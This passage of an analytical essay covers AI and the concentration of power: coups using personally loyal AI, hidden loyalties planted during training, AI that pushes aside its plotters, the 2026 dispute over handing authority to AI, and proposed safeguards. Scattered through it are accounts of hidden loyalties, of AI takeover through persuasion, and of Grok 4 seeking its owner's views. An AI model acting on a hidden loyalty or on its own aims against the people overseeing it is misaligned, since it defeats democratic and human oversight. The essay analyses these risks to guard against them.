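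If AI can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three ways this could come about:

- A head of state or company replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, and not to the law or the institution.
- Someone with access to the training builds in a hidden loyalty. The systems behave normally until he needs them, and later models may inherit the loyalty if AI helps to build them.
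- A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

These could combine. For example, a company might supply an army with drone-control software that has a hidden loyalty, and the generals would not know whom their drones would obey.

The first route might look legal for a long time. An elected president could replace officials with AI in the name of efficiency, and each replacement would remove someone who might have leaked a document or refused an order. If he later ignored an election result, parliament and the courts would still have their formal powers, but few people would be left whose refusal mattered.

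One reply is that armies and ministries buy equipment slowly and from several suppliers, which gives others time to notice. Another is that suppliers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as the KGB unit did. But that depends on who controls the training, since they could give the AI hidden loyalties instead. Other countries might also intervene, but they would be less willing to act against a state with much better weapons.

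In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats a related danger as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. In his scenario, human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. This requires no coup if a few owners receive most of a country's income and everyone else depends on them.

A small group that seized power with AI might not keep it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that the plotters would have to trust their AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to supervise it during the coup. If the AI had its own aims, the plotters would have removed everyone who could stop it. It might even push them aside without force. Linch expects superhuman persuasion to be important in many of the earliest ways AI itself could take over.

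Religious power can also become concentrated. China has required a licence to publish religious material online since 2022, and has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. A state with such rules can influence what every legal chatbot tells believers about scripture.

### Whether cheap advocacy helps small groups

The opposing argument is that AI spreads power by making advocacy cheaper. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a developer would gain $2 million from a building plan and 300 neighbours would lose $100 each, or $30,000 in total. If fighting the plan takes $50,000 worth of lawyers and planning experts, the neighbours won't fight it. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, fighting the plan costs each neighbour about $17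 and is worth doing.

A property developer could always afford experts, so cheaper advocacy makes a much bigger difference to neighbours contesting its plans. A Hindu congregation of 80 families could also use it to contest a refusal of planning permission for its temple.

The experiments with debaters support part of this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. A campaign with little money can now rent a better persuader than a wealthy campaign could hire two years ago, but it still has to get people's attention.

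However, advocacy that takes little effort can also drown people out. In 2017, before modern chatbots existed, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An official who receives 300 honest letters among 50,000 machine-written ones may ignore them all, which would favor groups that can still get a meeting.

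Cheap AI advocacy probably helps small groups in the many disputes that no AI supplier cares about. It helps less when the supplier is a party to the dispute. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Neighbours who fight one might be writing their objections with an AI supplied by the company that will use the data centre.

### The dispute of November 2026

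Until recently, people in the AI industry mostly discussed in private whether humans should keep control at all. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a lab employee who saw no alternative to rule by a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God". It was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

Ball calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He said at Harvard in October that he despises it, and that people share it because they think it is inevitable rather than good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). His evidence is that if believers in the consensus had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do now, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that liberalism might lose many of its foundations if autonomous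 AI companies started to outcompete human ones. In November he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, marked as his personal view.

A week later the argument became a public dispute between companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once AI is plainly better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, people will die if its decisions are refused. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should let drive once evidence shows they are safer.

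Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. *All Watched Over* (2026) objects that this would make AI systems like parents who reward and punish their human children, but acknowledges that Amodei stressed his deep uncertainty. Amodei also said, according to Mills, that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

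Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, made a similar argument from Genesis, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. As Castro reports, he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI with autocracy, which would not be justified even if more efficient. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop, especially where AI builds more powerful AI without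 enough human supervision.

Anthropic's CEO accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

The two sides seem to agree on governing. Altman has called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", which is close to what Amodei wrote. They are commercial competitors, so each has a reason to make the other's position sound worse.

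Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle difficult cases such as choosing who gets the next liver. A hospital sees this as a task that an AI might do better, while the patients on the waiting list see it as an exercise of public power, because somebody had to decide how much a young patient's extra years should count. People would keep real authority if they made that rule, could see how the AI applied it and could change it, but they would lose it if they told the AI to do whatever was best. Those who call for human control must draw the same line, since their products also make decisions for people.

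On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is the right test for AI that may have its own aims, because every form of influence in the table depends on people noticing when something goes wrong.

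### Limits on what AI may argue for

No single safeguard protects all six forms. Limits on persuasion mainly protect people's ability to vote and to set their own aims. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that leaves out a candidate for county office.

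Broader limits would cover more kinds of influence, but whoever writes them gains some of the supplier's power. A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, so officials have to judge what is neutral. China's rules openly favour one ideology. A narrower rule might be safer, such as one that forbids suppliers to use general-purpose assistants to promote their own political interests.

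### Disclosure of instructions

Publishing an AI's instructions helps people judge its owner's influence. After the South Africa episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions, according to IT-Online. That would help people spot a similar change to them, provided the published instructions were the ones in use.

Two months later, xAI's new model Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker. xAI responded by adding an instruction telling it not to. The behaviour came from how the model had learned to reason, so someone reading the earlier instructions could have missed it. Hidden loyalties would be even harder to find by reading a model's instructions.

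The law mostly requires other kinds of disclosure. Since August 2026 the EU has required suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Since October 2025 it has required political advertisements to show who paid for them. The American executive order, which covers only government purchases, lets suppliers meet its neutrality rule partly by disclosing their models' instructions.

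*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* reports that recognising a chatbot's bias did little to protect people from it, although knowing more about AI helped modestly. Disclosing such bias may therefore be more useful to journalists, regulators and rival suppliers than to individual users.

### Human-only offices

Reserving offices for humans protects their legal right to make decisions, as well as roles that people want a human to fill. Constitutions and ordination rules do this, and so do some newer laws. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy since August 2025, but the law exempts religious counselling. A chatbot may therefore act as a pastor there, and it is up to churches to object.

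Such rules can keep a person in office but leave them nothing to decide. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna had formal authority over every claim, but *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that they had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The EU's data protection rules generally give people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even though a human at the bank signs the refusal. The court looked at who really made the decision, and lawmakers could apply the same test to an AI that advises a minister. For example, they could record how often the minister departs from its advice, though a low rate might also mean that the advice was good.

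### Independent checking and plural suppliers

A parliament with its own analysts can make a counter-proposal, which strengthens an otherwise weak veto. Churches could train clergy to test popular chatbots on church doctrine. This expertise takes years to build and is easy to cut, especially while AI advice is working well. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

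Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outside experts to examine powerful models for hidden loyalties, and they want suppliers to guard against employees who might insert them. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require an independent test for hidden loyalties or political slant.

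Having several suppliers protects rival advisers and limits what any one owner can do. OpenAI's post also says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition only works this way if people can switch suppliers, and an assistant that has known someone for ten years is hard to give up. European law already gives people a right to transfer the personal data they have provided from one company to another, which could let a user move her history to a new adviser.

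Governments could also require their departments to buy advice from suppliers whose models don't share a base. This would reduce shared blind spots and make a coup harder, because a plotter would need several systems to obey him. It would protect less against AI systems pursuing their own aims if similar training had given them all similar ones.
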